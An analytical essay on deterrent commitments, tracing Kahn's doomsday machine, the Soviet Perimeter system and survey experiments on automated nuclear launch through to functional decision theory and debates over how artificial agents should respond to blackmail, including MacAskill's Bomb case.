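In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn described a device that would leave a rival no doubt about retaliation. His *doomsday machine* was a computer connected to sensors and to enough nuclear weapons to destroy all human life. If it detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, it would set off the weapons, and nobody could stop it. Kahn did not propose building it. He thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap and unlikely to go off by accident, and that the machine might meet those requirements. But he also thought a deterrent should be controllable, and the machine was not. If it failed to deter, it would kill too many people too automatically.

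The machine also has to be public. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds one but fails to tell the Americans, so it doesn't deter them, and it destroys the world. Dupuy's review of Ellsberg points out that the real superpowers did something similar when each gave lower-ranking commanders the power to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances and didn't tell the other. During the Cuban crisis, American forces harassed Soviet submarines without knowing that they carried nuclear warheads. Ellsberg took the secrecy as proof that deterrence was not the main purpose, though he also gave another explanation, that admitting to such a system would have terrified each country's own citizens and allies.

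The Soviet system called *Perimeter*, or "Dead Hand", was less automatic than its nickname suggests. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), someone first had to switch it on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a relatively junior official in a protected bunker. The table compares this system with the British letters and Kahn's machine.

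| | What sets it in motion | Who decides to fire | What a rival needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| British letters | The crew concludes that the government is gone | The prime minister in advance, or the commander if the letter leaves it to him | That the submarines and letters exist |
| Perimeter | An explosion, then silence from the leadership | The official in the bunker | That someone will survive with the power to launch |
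| Kahn's machine | A set number of explosions | Nobody, once it is on | That nobody can stop it |

Perimeter ensured that someone would be able to retaliate, but not that they would do so. A British letter ordering retaliation is a stronger commitment in this respect, although a rival cannot tell that the letter contains this order.

Training might make the person at the end of the chain of command almost as predictable as a machine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *The Ten Aporias of Our Time* recounts a conversation with a Russian missile officer. The writer suggested to him that launching his missiles would mean he had already failed in his main duty, to deter aggression, and that the launch would not save Russia. The officer hesitated, then answered that such matters were for politicians and that he and his colleagues did what they had trained to do. But Schwartz and Horowitz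 also recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. He judged the warning to be a computer error and did not pass it on to his superiors.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

As an alternative to a guaranteed response, Schelling proposed a *threat that leaves something to chance*. In his example, two mountaineers are tied together, and one wants something from the other. He can't credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in before that happens. He only has to be willing to accept some risk of disaster for a while, without ever choosing it.

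We can extend the two-move game to illustrate this with numbers. The attacker has gained 10 and the defender has lost 100. Suppose the attacker can still withdraw, which would return both to 0. Full retaliation would lower the defender's payoff by 400 and recover nothing. Instead, the defender puts its forces on an alert that has a one-in-four chance of starting a war by accident if the attacker stays. War would leave the attacker at −40, so its average payoff from staying is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5, which is worse than the 0 it gets by withdrawing. The alert lowers the defender's payoff by an average of 0.25 × 400 = 100 if the attacker stays and raises it by 100 if the attacker leaves. The defender therefore has reason to order the alert if it thinks the attacker is more likely than not to withdraw.

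An alert risks disaster, but it also gives the attacker a chance to back down before the worst happens. The defender can therefore gain something by running that risk even after an attack, when it would have no reason to retaliate outright. The lottery described earlier was different. The defender had to bind itself to the lottery beforehand, because if it were still free to choose after an attack, it would have refused to draw the lot.

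The method therefore works only while there is still something to save. It can help a government in a crisis, but not a submarine commander whose country has been destroyed, because nothing the enemy could do in response to a risk of war would bring the country back.

### Testing automated threats on members of Parliament

Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether handing the launch decision to a computer would make a nuclear threat more convincing. In theory it should, because a human leader can see that launching would be suicidal, whereas a computer does not weigh the costs unless programmed to. They compare automation to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

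In each of three experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, British respondents imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia, a member of NATO, in 2030. In the basic version, President Putin publicly warned NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the other versions, he said Russia would respond to such an attack by immediately launching at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. Either Putin kept control of the launch, or an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both cases, respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

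The first study recruited 800 members of the public in September 2023. All of them read a basic warning, then half read a nuclear threat in which Putin would decide and half read one involving an automated system. After the basic warning, 35 per cent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, 56 per cent did, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent).

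Respondents in that study read an explicit statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second study, with about 1,060 members of the public, dropped this statement because a real system might let humans override the computer. The third study used the milder wording with 117 members of Parliament, who read all three versions. The table gives the effect of automation compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control.

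| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (0.6 points) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | Lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (1.6 points) |

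MPs put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at 38.5 per cent if Putin kept control and 39.1 per cent if the system was automatic. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the system was automatic. On the researchers' seven-point scale, the difference was only 0.18.

This fits the theory poorly, because automation was supposed to change people's behavior by making the threat more believable. It seems to have changed what MPs would do without changing how believable they found the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, MPs may have thought they could justify backing down to voters more easily by pointing to an unprecedented machine. The experiments did not test either explanation.

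The studies also skipped a large part of the problem by telling respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system. A real target would have to find out whether the system existed, whether it was on and whether anyone could override it, so automation may add less to a real threat than it did in the first study. The scenario also concerned a threat used to protect an invasion, in which Putin would still be alive to change his mind. Governments have built automatic systems to retaliate after their own destruction, when a human chain of command is most likely to break.

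### What a false alarm costs

People who expect accidents may be more frightened of a machine, which helps the threatener as long as the accidents don't happen, but any that do happen harm the threatener too. A machine that fires on a false alarm attacks a country that has done nothing, and that country will probably fire back. A false alarm is therefore nearly as bad as a whole nuclear war.

Suppose a country would lose 100 in an attack and another 400 if it retaliated. Without any threat, it faces a 1 per cent chance of attack each year, so its expected loss is 1 a year. It builds an automatic retaliation system that cuts the chance of attack to 0.01 per cent. If the system never misfired, the expected loss would fall to 0.05 a year. But once in a hundred years, on average, a false alarm triggers the system and starts a war in which the country loses 500.

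| Arrangement | Loss from real attacks | Loss from false alarms | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Automatic system | 0.05 | 5 | 5.05 |
| Same system, with a human who has to approve the launch | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The machine prevents 99 in every 100 attacks, but still leaves the country five times worse off than having no threat. It would be better than no threat only if it misfired less than about once in 526 years. The last row shows the effect of adding a human check, assuming the human would stop nine in ten false alarms but fail to retaliate after one in ten real attacks. The attacker in the two-move game holds back if the chance of retaliation is above one in five, so a 90 per cent chance deters it just as well as certainty. In this example, the human check removes most of the danger with almost no loss of deterrence.

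To be 95 per cent confident that a machine is reliable enough, misfiring less than once in 526 years, its owners would have to watch it run for nearly 1,600 years without an error. Since they could not wait that long, they would have to rely on simulated attacks. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, warn that machine-learning systems for early warning would have this problem, because real missile launches are rare and intelligence about enemy weapons may be wrong. They add that a system which correctly reports "no attack" day after day will seem more accurate than it is, so the humans checking it may stop doing so. The 90 per cent success rate in the table could therefore be too high, and the human check would be less effective if the officer on duty had come to trust the machine.

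Under the American policy of *launch under attack*, a president who receives a warning may have to decide within minutes whether to retaliate, before anyone knows whether the warning is real. To allow more time, Falcone and colleagues support an alternative called *decide under attack*, in which the president can give a delayed order. The president cancels the order if the warning turns out to be false, but it stands if the president dies or loses contact. This works like a letter of last resort written for a single emergency, except that the president expects to be able to withdraw it. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might fake an attack convincingly on several warning systems and then cut communications before the president could cancel the order.

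In 2019 the American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own version of Dead Hand, because new weapons leave so little time to respond. But by May 2025, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, China, France, Britain and the United States had made policy commitments to limit the use of AI and automation in nuclear command and control. Russia, the one country known to have inherited a system like Perimeter, was not on their list. A government can drop such a commitment, and a rival would find it hard to check whether a person or a program makes the final decision.

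## A program that refuses blackmail

Anyone who has a computer program's code may be able to work out what the program would do in a situation that never arises, whereas a rival cannot read a prime minister's sealed letter. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) builds a case called *Counterfactual Blackmail* around this possibility. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher known for honesty and for predicting AI systems perfectly gets hold of its code. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus does nothing for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million in that time. The researcher is very cautious and will release the virus only if sure that the agent will pay.

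| What happens ($ millions) | Researcher | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| No virus | 0 | 0 |
| Virus released, agent pays | 100 | −100 |
| Virus released, agent refuses | −150 | −150 |

This is the two-move game again, with the researcher as the attacker. Once the virus is out, refusing leaves the agent 50 worse off than paying. An agent that picks the better option at that point will pay, and the researcher, who can see this in the code, releases the virus. If the code shows that the agent would refuse, the researcher doesn't release the virus.

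Refusal is therefore itself a deterrent commitment. To protect its $100 million, the agent must be willing to lose $150 million or more and to let the researcher lose as much. If the researcher correctly predicts the refusal, the agent never suffers that loss, however large it would have been.

### Why causal decision theory pays

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects in one's situation. Soares and Fallenstein describe it as the standard theory among academics. They explain it with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate paying, the agent cuts the arrows that lead into its act, sets the act to "pay" and works out what changes further along the arrows, then does the same for "refuse". The virus was released before the act, so its release stays fixed in both calculations. The agent loses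 100 if it pays and 150 if it refuses, so it pays.

Before the researcher has the code, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to refuse, because doing so would cause the researcher to hold back. The agent would gladly pay for the chance to do this. CDT thus again ranks policies and acts differently, since it recommends building agents that refuse but also recommends that an agent already facing the virus pay.

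One remedy is to build an agent that always follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Soares and Fallenstein call this *policy selection* and theories that use it *updateless*. The agent compares a policy of paying with a policy of refusing, finds that refusing is better, and so refuses when the virus appears. It can still respond to what it sees, since a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, but it doesn't use what it sees to choose a new policy.

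Gauthier's later theory also assessed whole policies, but it made an exception for apocalyptic threats. An updateless agent makes no such exception. It multiplies the loss from failure by the chance of failure, so it will risk any finite loss if the chance is small enough.

### A prediction made from old code

Policy selection does not protect the agent in a second case, *Retro Blackmail*. The virus and the demand are the same, but the researcher now has a copy of the agent's original code. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher takes the copy but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and uses the original code to predict whether the agent will rewrite itself and whether it will pay.

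The agent would benefit from rewriting itself to refuse, but an agent that follows CDT won't do so. The researcher bases the prediction on a copy of the agent's original code, which the agent can no longer affect. If the researcher predicts refusal, the virus isn't released and rewriting achieves nothing. If the researcher predicts payment, the virus is released anyway, and an agent that has bound itself to refuse loses $150 million instead of $100 million. The agent concludes that rewriting can only hurt. The researcher can find this reasoning in the original code, and so releases the virus and collects the money. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten to refuse.

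An agent that follows CDT can partly protect itself from blackmail by rewriting its own code. If it does so today, it can make itself refuse blackmailers who copy its code from tomorrow onwards, because the change will affect those copies. But it will see no reason to refuse those who copied it yesterday. Choosing among policies doesn't fix this if the agent still assumes that the old copy's output would be the same under every policy.

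Soares and Fallenstein identify that assumption as the mistake. The copy runs the same program and faces the same question about rewriting itself, so it will reach the same answer. An agent that took this into account would conclude that if it rewrites itself, the researcher will have predicted this and no virus will come.

### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) turns this idea into a general theory. The theory, known as FDT, treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent should ask which output would have the best results, counting its effects wherever something computes or predicts it.

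Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work, both will give 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, although neither affects the other. They say the two displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. When an FDT agent imagines deciding differently, it also imagines a different result for any accurate prediction of its decision, and for whatever follows from that prediction. It doesn't imagine changes to things that match its decision only by coincidence. Similarly, two calculators may both happen to be pink, but if one had been green, the other would still be pink.

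With the agent's model of the world left out of the notation, the two theories choose the act *a* that gives the highest value of these expressions:

CDT: E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome, and E is the average of V over everything the agent is unsure of. "Do" means setting a variable and recalculating whatever depends on it. CDT sets the physical act and holds the observation fixed, while FDT sets the output that the decision function gives for that observation. The agent uses the observation to identify which output it is choosing, but the observation need not occur in the imagined world.

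The consequences are easiest to see in *Mechanical Blackmail*. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1 million if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and once the program is running she cannot stop it. The program also sends the agent a letter to explain this. She predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program only if the agent would pay. The agent now has the letter. If it follows FDT, it reasons as follows:

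1. What it has to choose is the output of its decision function for the input "a letter has arrived".
2. If that output were "pay", the blackmailer would have predicted payment and run the program. The letter would have come, and the agent would lose $1,000.
3. If that output were "refuse", the blackmailer would have predicted refusal and left the program alone. No letter would have come, and the agent would lose nothing.
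4. Losing nothing is better than losing $1,000, so the output is "refuse".

The third step is hard to accept because the agent supposes that no letter was sent while holding the letter in its hand. It does not believe that refusing will make the letter disappear. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the imagined worlds are only tools for comparing outputs. They add that CDT relies on something similar, since a deterministic machine that follows CDT can perform only one act but has to imagine performing the others. If the blackmailer is perfect, no agent that reasons in these four steps will receive a letter.

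This also gives FDT an answer to MacIntosh's reversion problem, that an agent has reason to drop a useful intention once it has had its effect. An agent that follows FDT would not want to switch temporarily to CDT when the letter arrives, because the blackmailer would have predicted the switch, making the agent worth blackmailing. But this reasoning requires the agent to judge its choice partly by how it bears on something that has already happened.

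### When the predictor makes mistakes

A perfect predictor never puts the refusal to the test, but a fallible one sometimes will. Let the researcher's prediction be wrong with probability e, whether the agent would pay or refuse, and let the virus cost L million dollars. An agent that would pay faces the virus with probability 1 − e, so it expects to lose 100(1 − e). An agent that would refuse faces it only by mistake, with probability e, and expects to lose eL. Refusing is the better policy when

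eL < 100(1 − e).

If L is 150, this holds whenever e is below 0.4, so refusing is worthwhile as long as the researcher is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the researcher's predictions are more accurate, refusing can be worthwhile even when the possible loss is much larger.

| Error rate (e) | Refusing is better if L is below ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 |
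| 0.001 | 99,900 |

With an error rate of one in a hundred, it can make sense for an agent to commit to losing almost $9.9 billion rather than pay $100 million. But one in every hundred such agents will face the virus and lose the larger sum. When L is large, a small mistake in estimating e is expensive, as is a small mistake in the defender's estimate of the chance of attack.

FDT therefore allows giving in to blackmail in some cases. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer in their own example wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of refusers and makes no mistakes about agents that would pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses, even when it has the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. It would pay if the error rate were above 0.1 per cent.

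The agent can reduce its average loss from a virus released by mistake by refusing to pay only some of the time. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) includes random choice among the options open to a decision procedure, and someone who can read the code can see the odds. Suppose the virus also costs the researcher L, and the researcher cares only about average winnings. Releasing it is then profitable only if the chance of payment is above L/(L + 100), which is 99 per cent when L is 9,900. Blackmailing an agent that pays 98 per cent of the time is therefore still unprofitable, and if the virus is released by mistake, the agent loses 296 on average instead of the 9,900 it would lose by always refusing. Schelling's lottery reduced the expected harm from retaliation in the same way.

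### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it, and then published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his main example, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. You probably wouldn't have been blackmailed if you were someone who refuses, but he considers that irrelevant because you are being blackmailed. People in this position do better if they pay, since they lose a dollar instead of being ruined.

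Schwarz accepts that agents known to refuse blackmail face it less often, and that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime should take this into account. But he denies that this makes refusing rational for someone who has to decide now. Lewis had taken much the same view of nuclear retaliation.

One reader argued in the comments on Schwarz's post that a refuser can never be in the position Schwarz describes if the predictor is perfect, and that if the predictor is fallible, such cases are rarer than those in which refusers do better. Schwarz replied that he had meant fallible predictors. He thought a decision theory should be judged by how well its followers do in a wide range of problems, however they came to face them, but admitted he could not prove this was the better test.

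Another reader suggested that you can't assume you are the real victim, since you might be the hypothetical version of yourself whose choice the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. A program may have less reason to be sure, because the researcher might predict its choice by running a copy of the code on a fake demand, and the copy would receive the same message as the real agent. If an agent thinks it may be the copy and cares what happens to the original, it has an ordinary causal reason to refuse, because the copy's answer determines whether the researcher releases the virus.

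In a third reply, a commenter called James argued that FDT does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If ruin would cost you $100,000, for instance, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in 100,000 predictions. Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on the error rate, but pointed out that a blackmailer could be that accurate, and FDT would then recommend accepting ruin to save a dollar. On James's account such cases are rare but possible, and a later thought experiment called Bomb was designed to be one.

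Schwarz's second objection is that FDT depends on suppositions that nobody has defined. In Topper's notation, if the best decision function f gives the answer b in situation x, the agent has to ask what would follow if f(x) were c, even though f(x) = c is mathematically false. Mathematicians reason from false assumptions to derive contradictions, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, it would be true both that no letter would have come if FDT's output were "refuse" and that one would have come.

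It is also unclear how much else should change in the imagined world. If FDT gave a different answer to this blackmailer, it might also give a different answer to a kidnapper. An agent could then refuse to pay because refusing helps in some other situation. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what else would change, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They are encouraged that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims that may turn out to be false, and that people can often tell when someone is predicting them. Schwarz asked why the agent could not suppose instead that it is the kind of agent that refuses. That may be false, but it isn't impossible, and it seems to be enough for Counterfactual Blackmail, where the researcher is trying to find out whether the agent is of that kind.

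FDT asks the agent to suppose something broader, that every follower of FDT would choose the same way in the same situation. Schwarz thought this led to even stranger advice. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would prefer a miserable life to none. So he follows FDT, has children and is miserable, whereas a man who followed CDT would not have them. One commenter objected that the two followers face different problems, since the CDT follower's existence does not depend on what CDT recommends. James argued that the father's choice could not have been the same as the son's, because the father's own existence was not at stake in the same way. Schwarz answered that the son only needs reason to believe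 that the choice was the same.

His third objection is that FDT is not needed to resist blackmail. Schwarz imagines that Stormy threatens to reveal Donald's indiscretion, although this would expose her as a blackmailer. If Donald is so proud that he would rather have them both exposed than give in, then refusing is his best act under CDT, and if Stormy knows this she will leave him alone. In Counterfactual Blackmail, an agent would refuse if it minded giving in more than losing another $50 million. It would also be safe from Retro Blackmail, as long as its designers had put this pride into its original code. MacIntosh had wanted agents to change their own desires for this purpose, which seemed very hard, but a designer can avoid that difficulty by choosing an agent's desires from the start.

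Defenders of FDT reply that this changes the problem instead of solving it, because the original agent cares only about money. James added that if we may alter an agent's goals whenever its strategy does badly, we can no longer judge strategies. A designer may not mind that, but will have to decide how proud to make the agent. If its pride is worth $60 million, the agent refuses when the virus would cost $150 million and pays when it would cost $200 million. More pride would protect the agent against larger threats, but would also make it refuse blackmailers who make no predictions and send the same demand to everyone, and refusing them deters nobody. FDT would recommend paying them if the demand was smaller than the damage, although the agent would have to recognise which kind of blackmailer it faced.

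### Telling blackmail from deterrence

Some supporters of FDT want an agent to ignore other agents' threats but make deterrent commitments of its own. It would refuse the researcher's demand, for example, but promise to retaliate against anyone who attacked it. This works only if other agents heed its threats while it ignores theirs. If everyone ignored every threat, nobody could deter anything. Two agents that can both commit themselves may also end up bound to commitments that conflict.

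The agent could first ask whether the other side would still act if it knew the agent would ignore it. The researcher would not release the virus on an agent that was sure to refuse. Someone who gives a warning, in Schelling's sense, would act anyway, so an agent that refuses blackmail should still heed warnings. But the defender in the two-move game also commits itself to retaliate only because it expects the attacker to respond, so by this test its deterrent is just as much a threat as the virus.

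Decision theory can't supply a moral distinction between blackmail and deterrence, because it applies to agents with any goals, including robbers. Most people would see a moral difference between a robber who threatens to blow up a bank unless it hands over its money and a bank that has a policy of blowing up its own branches if anyone robs them. Designers could write their own moral views into an agent, but an opponent with other views would still regard the agent's deterrence as blackmail.

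Looking at how each side has bound itself doesn't help either. A driver who throws away the steering wheel might be trying to take something or protect something. An agent that follows FDT may not need to bind itself physically, because its code already shows what it would do.

A more useful comparison is with how the target would have fared without the other side. If the researcher had never existed, the agent would have lost nothing, but now it loses 100 if it pays and 150 if it refuses. In the two-move game, an attacker that holds back gets 0, the same as if there were no defender. On this view, a demand is blackmail if meeting it leaves the target worse off than it would have been without the other side, and deterrence if it only takes away what the target could have gained at the other side's expense.

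This test works well when both sides agree about who started with what. In Schwartz and Horowitz's imagined crisis, Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacks its forces there. If we start from the day before the invasion, Russia is using the threat to keep what it has stolen, but if we start from the day after, it is deterring an attack on its troops. Two agents with different starting points could apply the same test and each conclude that the other was the blackmailer.

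Another proposal is to avoid threatening anyone with whom one could gain by cooperating, and to reserve threats for agents whose values are irreconcilable with one's own. That would rule out deterrence in many of the cases where people have relied on it most. The United States and the Soviet Union both had much to gain by avoiding a war, but each still thought it needed to threaten the other.

The agent might also not need a sharp line between the two. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The second player can accept every fair offer and accept unfair ones just rarely enough to make them unprofitable. If a fair split is $5 each and the first player tries to keep $8, the second can accept with probability 0.6. The first player then gets $4.80 on average, less than the $5 from a fair offer. Someone who demands money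 in return for not releasing a virus has no fair claim to any of it, so the agent should refuse often enough that the attack brings no profit on average. When a demand is only slightly unfair, the agent refuses only occasionally, so an honest disagreement about what is fair need not always end in disaster.

The two sides still need similar ideas of what is fair, which is harder when one has worked more than the other or they value different things. An even split is not always reasonable. A silk merchant who gives half of his remaining silk to each highwayman he meets has only an eighth of it left after three. If highwaymen can read the merchant's policy, they can adapt their demands to it. One might offer to protect the merchant from other robbers along the road in return for a share of the silk. The merchant then has to work out how many other robbers there are, and whether this one would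 rob him if he refused.

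## Bomb: when the commitment is tested after all

An agent that refuses blackmail will occasionally meet a predictor that has misread it, and must then either give in or suffer the consequences of refusing. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill presents a similar case, *Bomb*, in which keeping to the policy is horrible and the benefit is small. You face two open boxes and must take one. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it.

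A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there. She ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take, planning to put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right and to leave Left empty otherwise. Only one in a trillion trillion of her predictions is wrong. She left a note saying she had predicted you would take Right, and so had put the bomb in Left.

You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and you know that nobody will ever predict your actions again. Taking Left therefore cannot build a reputation or protect you in a later encounter.

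FDT nevertheless recommends Left, because it evaluates that choice by supposing that your decision function outputs "Left". Under that supposition, the simulation would also have taken Left, the predictor would not have put a bomb in the box, and you would save $100. CDT recommends Right, because the bomb is already there and $100 is a small price for staying alive.

MacAskill argued that FDT's advice violates a principle he called *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which says that if you are certain what situation you are in and what each option would give you, you should choose the option that gives you the most. He thought any plausible decision theory had to respect this principle, since an agent with no uncertainty has no probabilities to weigh. He answered the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of a fact about the world by saying that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

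### The value of the policy before the fact

Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for you as this death. If your policy is to take Left even when you see a bomb, you will see one only if the predictor makes a mistake, so your expected loss is D/10²⁴. A policy of taking Right costs you $100. Left is the better policy when

D/10²⁴ < 100, or D < 10²⁶.

The same rule applied to the agent that refused to pay the researcher. If burning to death is as bad for you as losing a trillion dollars, the policy of taking Left costs you a trillionth of a dollar on average. If it is as bad as losing 10²⁷ dollars, the policy costs you $1,000 on average, and FDT recommends Right. The loss at which FDT switches to Right falls quickly as the predictor becomes less reliable.

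| The predictor errs once in | Left is the better policy if D is below about |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 million | $100 million |
| 1 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 trillion trillion | $10²⁶ |

### Outcomes that are arbitrarily bad

Whether a bad enough act can always outweigh the benefit of a commitment depends on the agent's *utilities*. These are numbers that represent how much the agent values each outcome, and the agent averages them when it is unsure what will happen.

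If utilities have no lower limit, then for any error rate above zero, some outcome is bad enough to make the commitment a mistake. If utilities are bounded, the worst outcome is only a finite number of times as bad as losing $100. If that number is a billion, the agent should be willing to commit to any act to save $100, including one that would kill everybody, as long as the predictor errs less than once in a billion times. That is hard to accept, but with unbounded utilities, tiny chances of enormous harm can dominate an agent's decisions.

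Some people may feel that no amount of money could make up for any chance of burning to death. FDT takes an agent's values as given, so it would recommend Right to them. But they would find it difficult to live by this preference. If driving a mile carries a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of death, that risk is 10¹⁶ times as large as the risk from the predictor's mistakes, and people drive a mile for much less than $100.

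One commenter on MacAskill's post suspected that Bomb owes much of its force to our trouble with tiny probabilities. He imagined a button that pays $100 but has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning you to death, and thought most people would refuse to press it, although no predictor is involved. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and, if necessary, raising the error rate. If the predictor errs once in 20 times, the policy of taking Left costs an average of $50, compared with $100 for Right. Under FDT, someone who can see the fine should still take Left and pay $1,000, even though Right would cost them only $100. Anyone who finds this foolish has an objection to FDT that doesn't depend on the outcome being a horrible death.

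### Whether anyone could believe the odds

Another commenter thought that someone who saw the bomb should conclude that they had been misinformed about the predictor. Suppose you are sure that you would take Left. Before looking in the boxes, you thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor was a fraud who tossed a coin to decide whether to place the bomb. The chance that you would find a bomb placed by a fraud was therefore one in two million, compared with one in a trillion trillion for a bomb placed by a real predictor's mistake. If you then see a bomb, fraud is about 5 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as a mistake. The rival that watched the chain store fight seven price wars had a similar reason to stop believing that the fights were accidents.

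This suspicion also changes which policy is best. If you allow for fraud from the start, the policy of taking Left has about a one-in-two-million chance of killing you. It is then the better policy only if D is below about $200 million, and many people would value avoiding a slow death at more than that. A follower of FDT with ordinary doubts might therefore take Right.

MacAskill's thought experiment stipulates that you have no such doubts, but the resulting advice applies only to an agent that remains certain of the predictor's error rate after seeing what looks like overwhelming evidence against it.

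### Losing a good bet

Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, defended FDT by comparing the unlucky agent to a gambler who loses a bet despite trillion trillion to one odds in his favour. The gambler has no reason to call the bet irrational. Demski proposed that anyone who states a decision problem should also explain how agents get into it, and should judge the agents by their average results over everything that could have happened. A commenter called Vaniver similarly said that we shouldn't call people stupid for boarding a plane that later crashed.

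But gamblers and passengers no longer have a choice when they learn they were unlucky, whereas you can still take Right. Vaniver's other example is closer to Bomb. A predictor offers to bet on a fair coin, paying you $2 if you win and collecting $1 if you lose. Nobody enforces the bet, but she pays only if she predicts you would have paid after losing. If you would pay, you gain 50 cents on average. If you follow Guaranteed Payoffs, you would keep the dollar after losing, so she never pays you when you win.

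Other commenters brought up *Parfit's Hitchhiker*. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 once you get there. In town, you know that paying would cost you $1,000 and gain you nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to keep the money. A driver who predicts this will leave you in the desert. One commenter added that the principle would also forbid retaliation after a nuclear attack.

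These examples show that agents who follow the principle often do worse overall, but Schwarz had already denied that this settles what to do once you are in the situation. Kavka and Lewis accepted what the principle implies about nuclear retaliation, so the retaliation example would not have persuaded them to abandon it.

Defenders of FDT also say that the situation is nearly impossible. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) emphasises that the agent's choice and the prediction both depend on the agent's decision procedure. An agent that takes Left will therefore almost never see a bomb, and Demski argued that a policy should give the case no more weight than its probability warrants. But the bomb is an extraordinary event only if you take Left, because if you take Right, the predictor was correct.

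### What the simulation saw

One commenter replied that you are almost certainly the predictor's simulation. Suppose you would take Left, and the predictor showed the simulation a bomb to see how it would react. The real you would see a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake, so if you see one, the odds are about a trillion trillion to one that you are the simulation. As in the blackmail case, even CDT could then recommend Left, to save the real you $100.

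MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulation saw a bomb. If it saw an empty left-hand box, it would have taken that box regardless of how it would have responded to a bomb. You would then know that you were real and that the predictor had made a mistake. FDT could recommend Right, because her prediction would not depend on how you respond to seeing a bomb.

The reply also fails if you care only about yourself. A simulation that will end as soon as it chooses gains nothing by saving someone else $100. But you might be real, in which case taking Left would burn you, so Right is safer. The commenter who made this point thought it counted against applying theories like FDT to people, who may well be selfish in this way. Designers, the commenter added, need not make an artificial agent selfish. Another commenter answered that even a selfish person would want to bind themselves to Left before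 opening their eyes. The first replied that the person has not done so and now has to choose.

### What counts as a prediction

FDT's advice also depends on how the predictor made her forecast. MacAskill imagined a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. If the predictor in Bomb worked like this, FDT would treat any match between your choice and her forecast as a mere correlation, and would recommend Right. MacAskill thought the method of prediction shouldn't matter so much. Some commenters thought it should, because choosing a different box would not change your nationality.

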